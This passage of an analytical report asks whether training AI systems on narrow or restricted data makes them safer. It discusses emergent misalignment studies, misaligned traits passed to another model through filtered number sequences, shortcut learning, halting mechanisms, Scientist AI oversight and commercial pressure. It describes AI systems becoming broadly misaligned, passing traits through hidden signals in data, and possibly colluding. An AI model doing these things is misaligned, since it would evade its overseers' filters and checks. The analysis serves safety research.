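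Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. This suggests that the broad change in behaviour may be easier for training to reach than one confined to the task, though other methods might separate the two.

These studies suggest that training on narrow data can have broad effects. They are weaker evidence against training a system narrowly from the start, because each model had already learned from a wide range of text. Betley and colleagues also describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse rather than directed at a goal, so the models may not have gained agency.

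Developers may not be able to tell what a model will learn from a narrow dataset. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a test in which a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, and filtering only for harmful content would not have prevented this.

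### Reliability

Restricting variety in training can make a system less reliable, because training does not correct shortcuts such as the one in CoinRun if the cue and the target always appear together. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to reach red things instead. A network trained on too few tasks may also memorise answers instead of learning a general method.

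One reply is that training can be narrow in subject but varied within it. The developer could paint the doors many colours without teaching the agent about anything except mazes. Even a little variety may be enough, as it was when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels. But the developer has to know what to vary, and people easily overlook cues that a network can use, such as the hospital markings that misled the pneumonia network. Some narrow jobs also have varied surroundings. Bengio and colleagues mention driving as a possible use for a narrow agent, yet a car may encounter floods, escaped horses and police officers directing traffic by hand.

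Developers could also make the system stop when it encounters something unfamiliar. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes an agent that learns from human feedback in one domain and halts when its situation differs too much from its training. Developers must balance false alarms against misses, as an animal does when watching for predators. If a person can easily take over, needless stops do little harm, so developers can make the system quick to halt. But on a motorway, stopping may be as dangerous as continuing. The halting mechanism could also miss a small but important difference, such as the colour of one door.

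Developers could instead accept some mistakes and limit the damage. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting a narrow agent's actions to its own domain and having a Scientist AI check the actions it proposes. This would not make the agent more reliable, and they warn that narrow agents might still collude.

The Scientist AI avoids much of the problem by learning from broad data. It is also meant to consider more than one explanation when several fit. If "reach a door" and "reach something red" explained the training equally well, it would give weight to both and report uncertainty when their predictions differed. So far, researchers have used the methods this requires only with fairly short theories about particular subjects, and with networks much smaller than the leading models.

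### Would restricted systems be useful?

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* suggests that a STEM AI might still help cure major diseases and could bring greater economic benefits than other kinds of advanced AI. But it could not help researchers make other AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about what people want. It might even increase the danger by speeding up technology without improving anyone's ability to control it.

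Many customers want systems that can handle unfamiliar work, so developers have made training more varied, as DeepSeek did with generated environments in 2025. In 2026, Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", according to the launch post from Kimi, its AI service. The company built a shared platform to check the quality of the environments, and says this work as a whole led to improvements in every domain.

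This demand makes voluntary restriction unlikely. A developer that restricted its training while its competitors did not would probably fall behind on unfamiliar tasks, as DeepSeek's more narrowly trained version did. Limiting the supply of environments would also be difficult, because language models can now generate thousands of them. Even a developer that used few environments would usually start with a model already trained on most of the text on the internet.

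Removing a dangerous topic conflicts less with developers' interests than restricting variety does. Moonshot removed hacking material while expanding its training in other areas, and K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that removed most of the variety would lose much of what it wanted from the training. Restrictions on variety are therefore most feasible where a narrow system is valuable, as in protein folding, and least feasible for the general-purpose agents that prompted the proposal.
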